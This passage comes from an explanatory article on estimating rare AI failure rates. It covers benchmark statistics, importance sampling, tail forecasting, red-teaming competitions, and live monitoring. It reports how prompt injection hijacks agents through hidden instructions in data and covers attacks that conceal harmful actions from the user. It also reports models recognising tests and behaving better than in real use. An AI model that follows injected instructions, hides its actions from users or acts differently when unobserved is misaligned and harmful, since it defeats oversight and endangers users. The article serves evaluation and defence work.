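Here r is the acceptable failure rate divided by the unacceptable one. If r is 0.5, 100,000 trials without a failure can halve the odds that the system is unsafe only if the unacceptable rate is at least about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for failures rarer than that, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

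The budget of 100,000 is Kaur's assumption. A company that automated ten million short conversations would lower the limit a hundredfold, but the judge's false alarms would then become a serious problem. The choice of acceptable rate matters much less, because even a rate of almost zero would only halve the limit.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. When the unacceptable rate is 0.01%, one failure in 520 trials nearly doubles the odds that the system is unsafe, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%. When the unacceptable rate is above about 0.13%, the clean result is the stronger evidence, which Kaur presents as a corrective to people who dismiss benchmarks. At an unacceptable rate of 1%, however, even a single failure in 520 trials is evidence that the system is acceptable, because an unacceptable one would fail about five times on average. The clean result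 is then stronger evidence for the same conclusion, so this isn't a case of good news outweighing bad.

### A test has to separate safe systems from unsafe ones

The same reasoning applies to red-teaming if we replace the two failure rates with q₁, the chance that a red-teaming campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and q₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. Each independent campaign that finds nothing multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

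In the earlier audit example, q₁ was 75% and q₀ was zero, so a clean report multiplied the odds of a fault by 0.25.

Kaur uses invented values to show why the gap between q₁ and q₀ matters. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same if unsafe systems failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns divide the odds by less than eight. If both figures are 90%, a failed campaign leaves the odds unchanged. This could happen if the red-teamers counted any rude reply as a success, because they would then succeed against almost every chatbot. A high attack success rate therefore does not guarantee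 that a failed campaign is reassuring.

To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a system they know is unsafe. The bank could leave a known leak in a copy of its chatbot and see how many red teams find it. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build such reference models, but almost none report how often their tests catch them. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable. The control can also mislead testers. If the real system recognises that it is being tested and behaves better than usual, the campaign is less likely to expose its faults than the control's.

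The whole campaign counts as one trial here, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the last reply. A second independent trial needs a different expert, or at least a fresh start with nothing carried over. Kaur thinks counting each message as a trial is the most likely way for evaluators to make their results look better than they are.

### What aircraft engineers learned about failure-free testing

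Engineers ran into the same limit decades ago with aircraft software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails. Observing one failure would take over a million years on average with a single copy, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

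In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, worked out what to expect of software that has run for some time without failing. They gave a simple formula for an observer who starts with no opinion about its reliability. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of a further t hours without one is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The software therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. By the same reasoning, the bank's 2,000 clean conversations give it even odds of another 2,000. Its chance of getting through a month of 100,000 conversations without a disclosure is 2,000/102,000, or about 2%.

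Most observers start with some opinion, and Littlewood and Strigini asked how much evidence other than testing could add. A developer's record helps a little. If ten earlier products from the same process all met their targets, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will is 11/12. A good record and a clean test together give modestly more confidence than either alone. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only a thousand, must already believe it has those odds before the test begins.

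Repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first and the remaining ones are rarer. Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for another program and estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so when the bank changes its filter, it can't simply add the clean conversations from before the change to those from after it.

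Most chatbots don't need the reliability of a flight computer, and conversations are much cheaper to test than flying hours. But the same arithmetic applies to both, and so does the engineers' practical response. Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the wider system so that nobody has to depend on complex software being extremely reliable. They cited British nuclear guidance under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever the test results. If the bank restricts the chatbot to the logged-in customer's records, it needs much less evidence about what the model might say.

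### Importance sampling

The calculations so far treat each trial as a pass or a fail. But a language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give, and anyone with the model's weights can calculate that probability for an answer the model has not yet produced. Two recent methods use these probabilities to study failures too rare to count.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing each request once can miss most of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. The researchers gave five small, openly available models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no tricks in the wording. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. The researchers then had it choose words at random in proportion to their probability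 and drew 10,000 answers to each request. At least one answer was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. The same change raised the share from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B.

Part of the 74% could be false alarms from the judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model will seem to fail at least once on 63% of requests when it answers each one 10,000 times. The Olmo result suggests that this judge makes false alarms much less often. Even if every failure it found in Olmo was a false alarm, it wrongly flagged only about one harmless answer in 50,000. At that rate, false alarms would account for only about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points. Most of the finding therefore looks real, unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's answers much more often than Olmo's.

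Drawing 10,000 answers to every request means more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter a copy of the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, draw answers from that copy, and then give each harmful answer a weight to correct for how much likelier the copy was to produce it. For k answers from the altered copy, the estimate is:

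probability of harm ≈ (1/k) × Σ [P(answer, original) / P(answer, altered)] × h(answer)

The first P is the probability that the original model gives the answer, and the second is the probability that the altered copy does. The judge's verdict, h, is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose a request has only two possible harmful answers. The original model gives answer A 8 times in 100,000 and answer B twice in 100,000, so the true probability of harm is 1 in 10,000. The altered copy gives A 40% of the time and B 20% of the time. The weight for A is 0.00008/0.4 = 0.0002, and the weight for B is 0.00002/0.2 = 0.0001. In a typical set of ten answers from the copy, four are A, two are B and four are harmless. The weights add up to 4 × 0.0002 + 2 × 0.0001 = 0.001, and dividing by ten gives the correct value, 0.0001. Ten answers from the original model would almost certainly contain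 no harmful ones.

Real sets of answers vary, and how much they vary depends on the copy. A copy that is too similar to the original still rarely gives harmful answers, while one that is too different mostly gives harmful answers that the original would hardly ever give, so the estimate depends on a few answers with large weights. Angell and colleagues therefore tried a range of copies on a tenth of the requests and picked the one they expected to give the steadiest estimates.

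The researchers' estimates from 1,000 answers per request by the chosen copy generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Across their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than plain sampling, and it could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method is difficult to check on anything much rarer. At 1 in 10,000, the comparison set of 10,000 ordinary answers contains one harmful answer on average, and the researchers left out requests for which it contained none. They estimate the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 gives a harmful answer to one particular request at 5 in a trillion, but no practical number of ordinary answers could confirm that.

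The method also assumes that the altered copy can give every harmful answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues can guarantee this by blending the copy with the original. But a sample of 1,000 answers may still miss a kind of harm that the copy rarely produces, and the estimate will then usually be too low, with no sign of the error. The method needs the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own model, but a bank that rents the model over the internet cannot. So far Angell and colleagues have tested it only on single exchanges, with models that do not reason in writing before they answer.

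Each estimate also applies to one exact wording, so it is of little use for predicting how the model will respond when another customer phrases the same question differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways and found that the probability of harm often changed by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst rewording.

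### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

The second method predicts the risk of prompts that nobody has tried yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measures the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. It then tracks how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows. The forecasts can therefore start from a test in which no answer was harmful.

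The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line at the high end:

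log(share of prompts above the score) ≈ a × score + b

They fit the line to the ten riskiest test prompts and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The exponent halves, from −8 to −4. On a straight line it halves again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, so the riskiest prompt in 10,000 should have a 1 in 100 chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. The bank could test 1,000 prompts, see no failures, and still learn that a month of 100,000 conversations will probably include one with a 10% chance of a harmful answer.

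Evaluators can also use the forecast to estimate the chance of at least one failure in a month of use. That chance may be high even if no single prompt is very risky. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 10%.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated prompts asking for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their two base models. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 prompts to 90,000. Some misses were large enough that the average error across all settings was about 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to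 the scores of all the test prompts, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

The straight-line method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. For a bank deciding whether to launch, a method that tends to overestimate is safer, but this one still gives false reassurance in about a third of cases. Each line is also based on only ten prompts, so a few unusual ones can shift the whole forecast.

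Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which requires little compute to calculate from the model's word probabilities. But real harmful answers can take countless forms. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would produce such an answer more than half the time. This version involves paying for about a million answers, but it doesn't require access to the model's weights or probabilities.

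Importance sampling could reduce that effort by supplying the probabilities to extrapolate from. In a related combination, Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and used the results to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the split was random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be a harder test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains AI agents so that their most extreme risks are easier to forecast.

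Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, because measuring the true answer at larger scales would have cost too much. They expect the line to continue to billions of prompts but have not shown that it does. They also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same source as the test prompts. A bank can roughly meet this assumption for ordinary customers by sampling prompts from a small trial launch. An attacker who uses each refusal to revise the next message breaks the assumption, and the experiments did not simulate such attackers.

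## How does the failure rate change when someone is trying to cause the failure?

Unlike ordinary customers, attackers choose their questions to make the bank's chatbot fail. Suppose the chatbot discloses someone else's details half the time when a customer asks about a joint account that a couple has divided, and never otherwise. If one conversation in 250 concerns such an account, the failure rate in ordinary use is 0.2%. An attacker who finds this weakness will ask only about such accounts and will succeed half the time.

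Attackers also learn from refusals, keep trying, and tell each other what works. A random sample of customer conversations contains none of this, so an upper confidence bound from that sample puts no limit on what an attacker can achieve.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

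With a 3% chance per attempt, an attacker has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 100. This assumes that all targets (things the attacker wants the system to do, such as reveal a balance or send a payment) are equally weak. The average would still be 3% if attempts succeeded 30% of the time on a tenth of the targets and never on the rest.

| Attempts per target | Targets broken if each has a 3% chance | Targets broken if a tenth have a 30% chance and the rest none |
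|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 95% | 10% |

A test with one attempt per target cannot distinguish these two systems, although a persistent attacker would break nearly every target in one and only a tenth of the targets in the other.

Real targets also vary in how easily they can be attacked. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario with the extra safeguards off. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts when the model was writing software and 0.54% when the model was operating a computer through its screen. If every scenario had been equally weak, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about two-thirds of them. It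 did so in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of the 14 computer scenarios. All 15 or so successes in the computer tests came from that one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. Because only 14 computer scenarios were tested, the result is consistent with up to a third of similar scenarios being breakable.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark in which one AI agent attacks and another defends, shows a similar spread. With both agents running on the model gpt-oss-20b, the attacker had 50 tries at each of 21 scenarios. It succeeded more than 70% of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20% of the time in nine, including three where it never succeeded. Even those three may not be safe, because 50 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 5.8%, and at that rate 100 attempts would almost always include at least one success.

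### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Testers can rarely afford as many attempts as a patient attacker with a computer program. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate the results of a long attack from a short one. They describe the spread of success chances across harmful requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. One of its parameters, α, is small when many requests have a chance close to zero. If n attempts per request leave some requests unbroken, the share still unbroken after a larger number N is:

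unbroken after N ≈ unbroken after n × (n/N)^α

If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% should survive 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in attempts cuts the surviving share by the same factor. The attack success rate therefore keeps rising, but much more slowly than if all requests were equally weak. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) investigates why the same kind of slow curve appears when language models repeatedly attempt math problems.

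Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their average error was under 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simple baseline. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small changes to the text of a request did worse than another method on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. A developer who ranks threats by their success on the first attempt could therefore prepare for the wrong one.

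The formula's predicted success rate always climbs towards 100%, so it can't describe a system with targets that never break. It also treats attempts as independent, so an attacker who learns from refusals may do better than it predicts. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted values are specific to one set of requests and one method of attack.

### Two public competitions

Attackers who learn and adapt are hard to model, so researchers have recruited large numbers of people to attack AI systems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition run by Gray Swan AI, a company that hosts public red-teaming contests, and sponsored in part by AISI. For a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make AI agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as shopping for a customer. Participants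 could type messages to the agent directly or hide instructions in data it would read. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded.

The organisers divide successes by user sessions instead of attempts, which gives an overall rate of 12.7%. A participant could presumably make several attempts in one session. Hidden instructions had a success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct messages.

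The organisers then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the attacks, taking up to five good ones for each combination of model and forbidden behaviour. They tried these attacks on 19 models. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with a single attack per behaviour. With 10 to 100 attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all the behaviours, including some models that had not been in the competition.

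The 3.4% and near-100% figures are both correct. The 3.4% figure is a rate per attempt and includes every failed idea from every participant, even beginners. The near-100% figure is a rate per behaviour and applies to an attacker who starts with the best results of a month's work by 2,000 people.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition limited to hidden instructions. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked agents running on 13 models for a prize pool of $40,000. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user.

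Participants held 271,588 chats, each a single attempt at an attack, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. They saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, so the 67,634 chats they submitted were the ones that looked promising. The success rate among those was 12.8%. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all chats, which gives rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Counting behaviours instead gives much higher figures. Participants broke Opus 4.5 on 13 of 37 behaviours (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37.

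The measured failure rate also depends on whether the attack must be hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but in nearly half of those cases its final reply failed the judges' criteria. If the bank cares about the payment and not whether the customer notices, 16% is the more relevant figure.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to one-step attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know that much. But the bound may not hold for a skilled attacker, because the average includes all the failed experiments. When the researchers replayed successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally worked against, at least half worked again. An attacker with a finished attack on Opus 4.5 therefore has a chance of success closer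 to one in two than one in 200.

An attack's reliability matters when the attacker has only one chance. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a strict measure of reliability that counts a request as broken only if all N attempts succeed. This rate falls as N grows, while the usual "at least one success" rate rises, so a report on repeated attempts needs to state which rate it gives.

The competition also showed that sharing attacks helps attackers. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked on 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks also carried over between models, mostly from those that were harder to break to those that were easier. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, but none of those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

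### Known attacks and new ones

A system may resist every published attack and still be vulnerable to one written for it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured the difference between the two in an experiment on taking over an agent through hidden instructions, which it calls agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes the experiment, which used AgentDojo, a public test with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to such attacks.

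The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI red-teamers then developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of the office tasks and tried them on other office tasks they had held back, so that they could not tune the attacks to the test itself. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings, which they were not designed for.

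CAISI then tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every case had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, 25 attempts would almost always have produced at least one success, so all 25 must have failed in about a fifth of the cases. The tasks ranged in severity from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, so CAISI recommends reporting results for each task as well as the average.

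The model is now old, and the 81% is weak evidence about current ones. The gap between known and new attacks has persisted. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) notes that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, doing too well for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic has retired the benchmark from the 2025 competition for the same reason. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that security tests must keep changing because attackers don't have to use the attacks in a benchmark.

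Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study of agents that university researchers had trained to resist hidden instructions. Off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts, but attackers who kept rewriting their instructions for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of attempts and the second is a share of tasks, and the researchers had picked those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected model. Even so, the 0.5% figure alone would lead a reader to underestimate a persistent attacker. The researchers also found that automated attack tools tend to reuse one trick in new wording, so thousands of recorded successes may come from only a few weaknesses.

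### What developers publish

Some system cards now show how attackers' success rate rises with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, the technology site VentureBeat reports a success rate of 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200, which fell to 57.1% within 200 with safeguards on. The same model had no failures in a restricted coding environment. Anthropic's more recent card for Opus 5 uses a newer benchmark, built from 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models, and stops at 15 attempts.

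The last column of this table shows what the formula for equally weak targets would predict from the single-attempt rate.

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if all targets were equally weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
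| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The prediction is too high in every row, so extrapolating from a single-attempt rate with the simple formula exaggerates the risk from persistence. But quoting the single-attempt rate alone understates that risk, by a factor of ten for Opus 5. Most of the rows can't be used to rank the models because they come from different tests. The last three share a benchmark, but comparisons among them are still limited because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while OpenAI's may have had some.

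Many developers do not publish these curves. Of the four that VentureBeat compared in mid-2026, only Anthropic showed how attack success grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI reports an average success rate of 3.77% for hidden instructions against GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* rightly distinguishes this figure from the probability of a breach in real use. A bank would also need to know whether the average comes from a few very weak settings or from a small weakness in all of them.

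Gray Swan's new independent *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes test results for models from many developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the share of prompt-injection tests in which a model failed within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The tracker's results for chemical and biological misuse use a single attempt, so they aren't directly comparable with the prompt-injection figures.

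### Measuring effort instead

A success rate doesn't measure how much effort an attacker needs. Testers can instead measure the attempts, money or hours of expert work it takes to get the first success. If every target were equally weak, an attacker with a single-attempt success rate of p would need 1/p attempts on average, which is about 32 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 500 for Opus 5.

When some targets are harder to break than others, the average number of attempts needed is not a usable measure, because some targets may never break. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They record how long each of those patients has survived so far, and report the time by which half of all the patients have died. Testers can do the same and report how many attempts it took to break half the targets. For Opus 4.5 that number is between 10 and 100. For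 Opus 5 it is more than 15, but how much more is unknown because the test stopped at 15 attempts.

Attempts are a natural unit for automated attacks, which take little effort to repeat, while hours suit human experts, who may spend a whole day preparing one message. To measure hours to the first success, testers would give several experts the same access and goal and time how long each takes to succeed. Total hours can't replace this measurement, because if 100 testers spend 2,000 hours on a model between them, the first success could come in ten minutes or on the last day.

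The effort an attack takes depends heavily on who is attempting it and what they already know. A few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results of the 2026 competition. After someone publishes a working template, the next attacker may need minutes where the first needed days. An estimate in expert hours therefore describes the effort of discovering an attack, and it can go out of date overnight. Automated red-teamers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, a model trained to find attacks, may also make human hours a worse measure of the effort an attack requires.

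### If a determined attacker always wins

Some security specialists object that these numbers are irrelevant. Participants in both competitions broke every model, and if a target can be broken at all, the chance of at least one success approaches certainty with enough attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The article also reports more hopeful evidence that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 web-browsing scenarios, with ten attempts per scenario and Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. By the usual calculation, up to 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be breakable within ten attempts, and more attempts might break others.

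The objection is right that a low failure rate does not make a system secure. But it assumes that attempts take no money or effort, that nobody is watching, and that a successful attack works forever.

If each attempt costs a thief $1 and a stolen bank statement sells for $100, then at a 3.1% success rate each statement costs about $32 to steal, and the theft is profitable. At 0.2%, each statement costs about $500 to steal, and a thief who works out the cost will go elsewhere.

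Detection matters even to an attacker who doesn't care about money. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts raise the chance of being noticed. Suppose the bank detects a failed attempt with probability d and then blocks the attacker for good. The chance that the attacker succeeds before the bank blocks them is:

p / [p + (1 − p) × d]

If d is 5%, an attacker with a 3.1% success rate per attempt succeeds before being blocked 39% of the time, and one with a 0.2% rate does so about 4% of the time. Without detection, both would eventually succeed. These figures understate the bank's risk because a blocked attacker may return under another name, but the difference between the two rates still matters.

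The speed of repair limits the damage after a success. If a working attack yields 100 disclosures a day, the bank loses 200 records if it closes the hole in two days and 3,000 if it takes a month. (Whether such repairs hold is another matter.)

For some attacks, the single-attempt success rate is the relevant measure. Someone who hides an instruction on a popular web page needs only one version of it, and every agent that reads the page is a new trial. If agents read the page 100,000 times, about 200 would be hijacked at a success rate of 0.2%, and about 3,100 at 3.1%. No single operator would see repeated attempts, so monitoring for a suspicious series of failures would not help much.

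The objection is strongest where a single successful attack is intolerable, such as one that obtains detailed help with a biological weapon, or where the attacker can practise unseen. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published, can attack it in private as many times as they like, and no supplier can block them or repair their copy. Planning for that setting should rely on the success rate after a very large number of attempts, because a low rate on the first attempt offers almost no protection.

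## How are failure rates measured while a system is in use?

Before launch, the bank's staff made up the test conversations. The failure rate in the test report may no longer be accurate once the chatbot is in use, because customers now write the messages and the bank and its suppliers keep changing the software.

### Why the rate changes after release

Public test prompts are not much like everyday questions. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Whether similarity was measured by words or by meaning, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 to 0.19 against each other but only about 0.06 against the real queries.

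LMSYS-Chat-1M records ordinary use, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. The benchmarks could differ greatly from everyday questions and still resemble what attackers send, as their designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would show whether they do.

A test that finds no failures is evidence of a low failure rate only for conversations like those in the test. Suppose none of the bank's 2,000 test conversations was in Polish, but 10% of customer conversations are in Polish and the chatbot discloses something it shouldn't in 2% of those. The failure rate in use would be at least 0.2%, even if the test found no failures.

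The chatbot changes too. The bank may rewrite its instructions, replace a filter or connect a new tool, and the supplier may update the model. A gradual change in what users type, or in how well the system handles it, is called drift. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For a typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between that model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during these periods, so the variation did not come from users alone.

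### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Suppose the bank's chatbot recognises 90% of test conversations and discloses nothing in those, but fails in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real. The failure rate measured in testing would be 0.1%, while the rate in use would be close to 1%.

Williams and colleagues looked for this kind of recognition in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, using tests set up much like those used for the company's system cards. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. In every group of tests, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests. It classified only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, mostly ones where people were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. It usually recognized the tests by their format, such as exam-style questions.

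A model that can spot a test when asked may still not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also used a program to read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 writes before it answers. In tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, the reasoning mentioned being tested in 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In tests for reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring instead of doing the task, the reasoning mentioned a test in only 1.2% of cases but discussed human oversight in some way in 76%.

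These figures show that GPT-5.2 often knew it was in a test, but not how much this lowered its failure rate. They also come from one model, and the second check would miss a model that noticed a test without writing it down. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes a more worried insider, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models that believe nobody is watching. It also quotes Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research, who sees strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks for very long-term goals, but doubts that we can infer much about other settings from test results.

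### Reading a sample of real conversations

The most direct way to measure the failure rate in use is to randomly sample conversations from the bank's records and have staff label them, using the test's definition of a disclosure. Every conversation is equally likely to be chosen, so the result describes ordinary traffic without assumptions about what customers type.

Random sampling is inefficient for rare failures. If the true rate is 0.1%, staff who read 10,000 conversations will find about ten failures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%. Random sampling also misses harm that leaves no trace in the text, such as a customer acting on plausible but wrong advice.

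The bank can find more failures for the same effort by using a classifier to decide which conversations staff should read. Suppose the classifier flags 0.5% of conversations. Staff read a random sample from the flagged group and another from the rest, then combine the results:

failure rate = (share flagged × failure rate among flagged) + (share unflagged × failure rate among unflagged)

| Group | Share of traffic | Conversations read | Disclosures confirmed | Contribution to the overall rate |
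|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.5% | 200 | 40 (20%) | 0.10% |
| Unflagged | 99.5% | 10,000 | 0 | between 0 and about 0.03% |

The classifier flags 0.5% of conversations, and 20% of the flagged sample contained disclosures, so flagged disclosures make up 0.10% of all conversations. The unflagged sample contained no disclosures, but by the rule of three the failure rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.03%. The overall rate is therefore between 0.10% and about 0.13%, if the 20% is exact. Because the flagged sample had only 200 conversations, the true share could be from about 15% to 26%, which would put the flagged contribution at 0.07% to 0.13%. In a month of 100,000 conversations the classifier flags about 500, so staff could read all of them and remove that uncertainty.

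Combining the two samples would give a disclosure rate of 0.39% (40 in 10,200 conversations). That is about four times too high, because staff read a far larger share of the flagged conversations than of the rest.

If staff stopped reading unflagged conversations, managers would have no idea how much the classifier misses. Managers may be tempted to stop because this group takes up nearly all the reading and staff find nothing in it. Even after staff read 10,000 unflagged conversations without finding a disclosure, the classifier could be missing nearly a quarter of all disclosures (0.03% out of 0.13%).

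### Rare conversations about mental health

The best-known published figures from live use concern how often people in distress write to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what share of users and messages show signs of three problems, and how much a model update reduced the share of replies that fell short of the company's guidelines. The last column of the table is calculated from OpenAI's published scores on its own difficult test conversations.

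| Sign in the conversation | Users in a given week | Messages | Drop in poor replies, live use | Drop in poor replies, difficult tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 89% |
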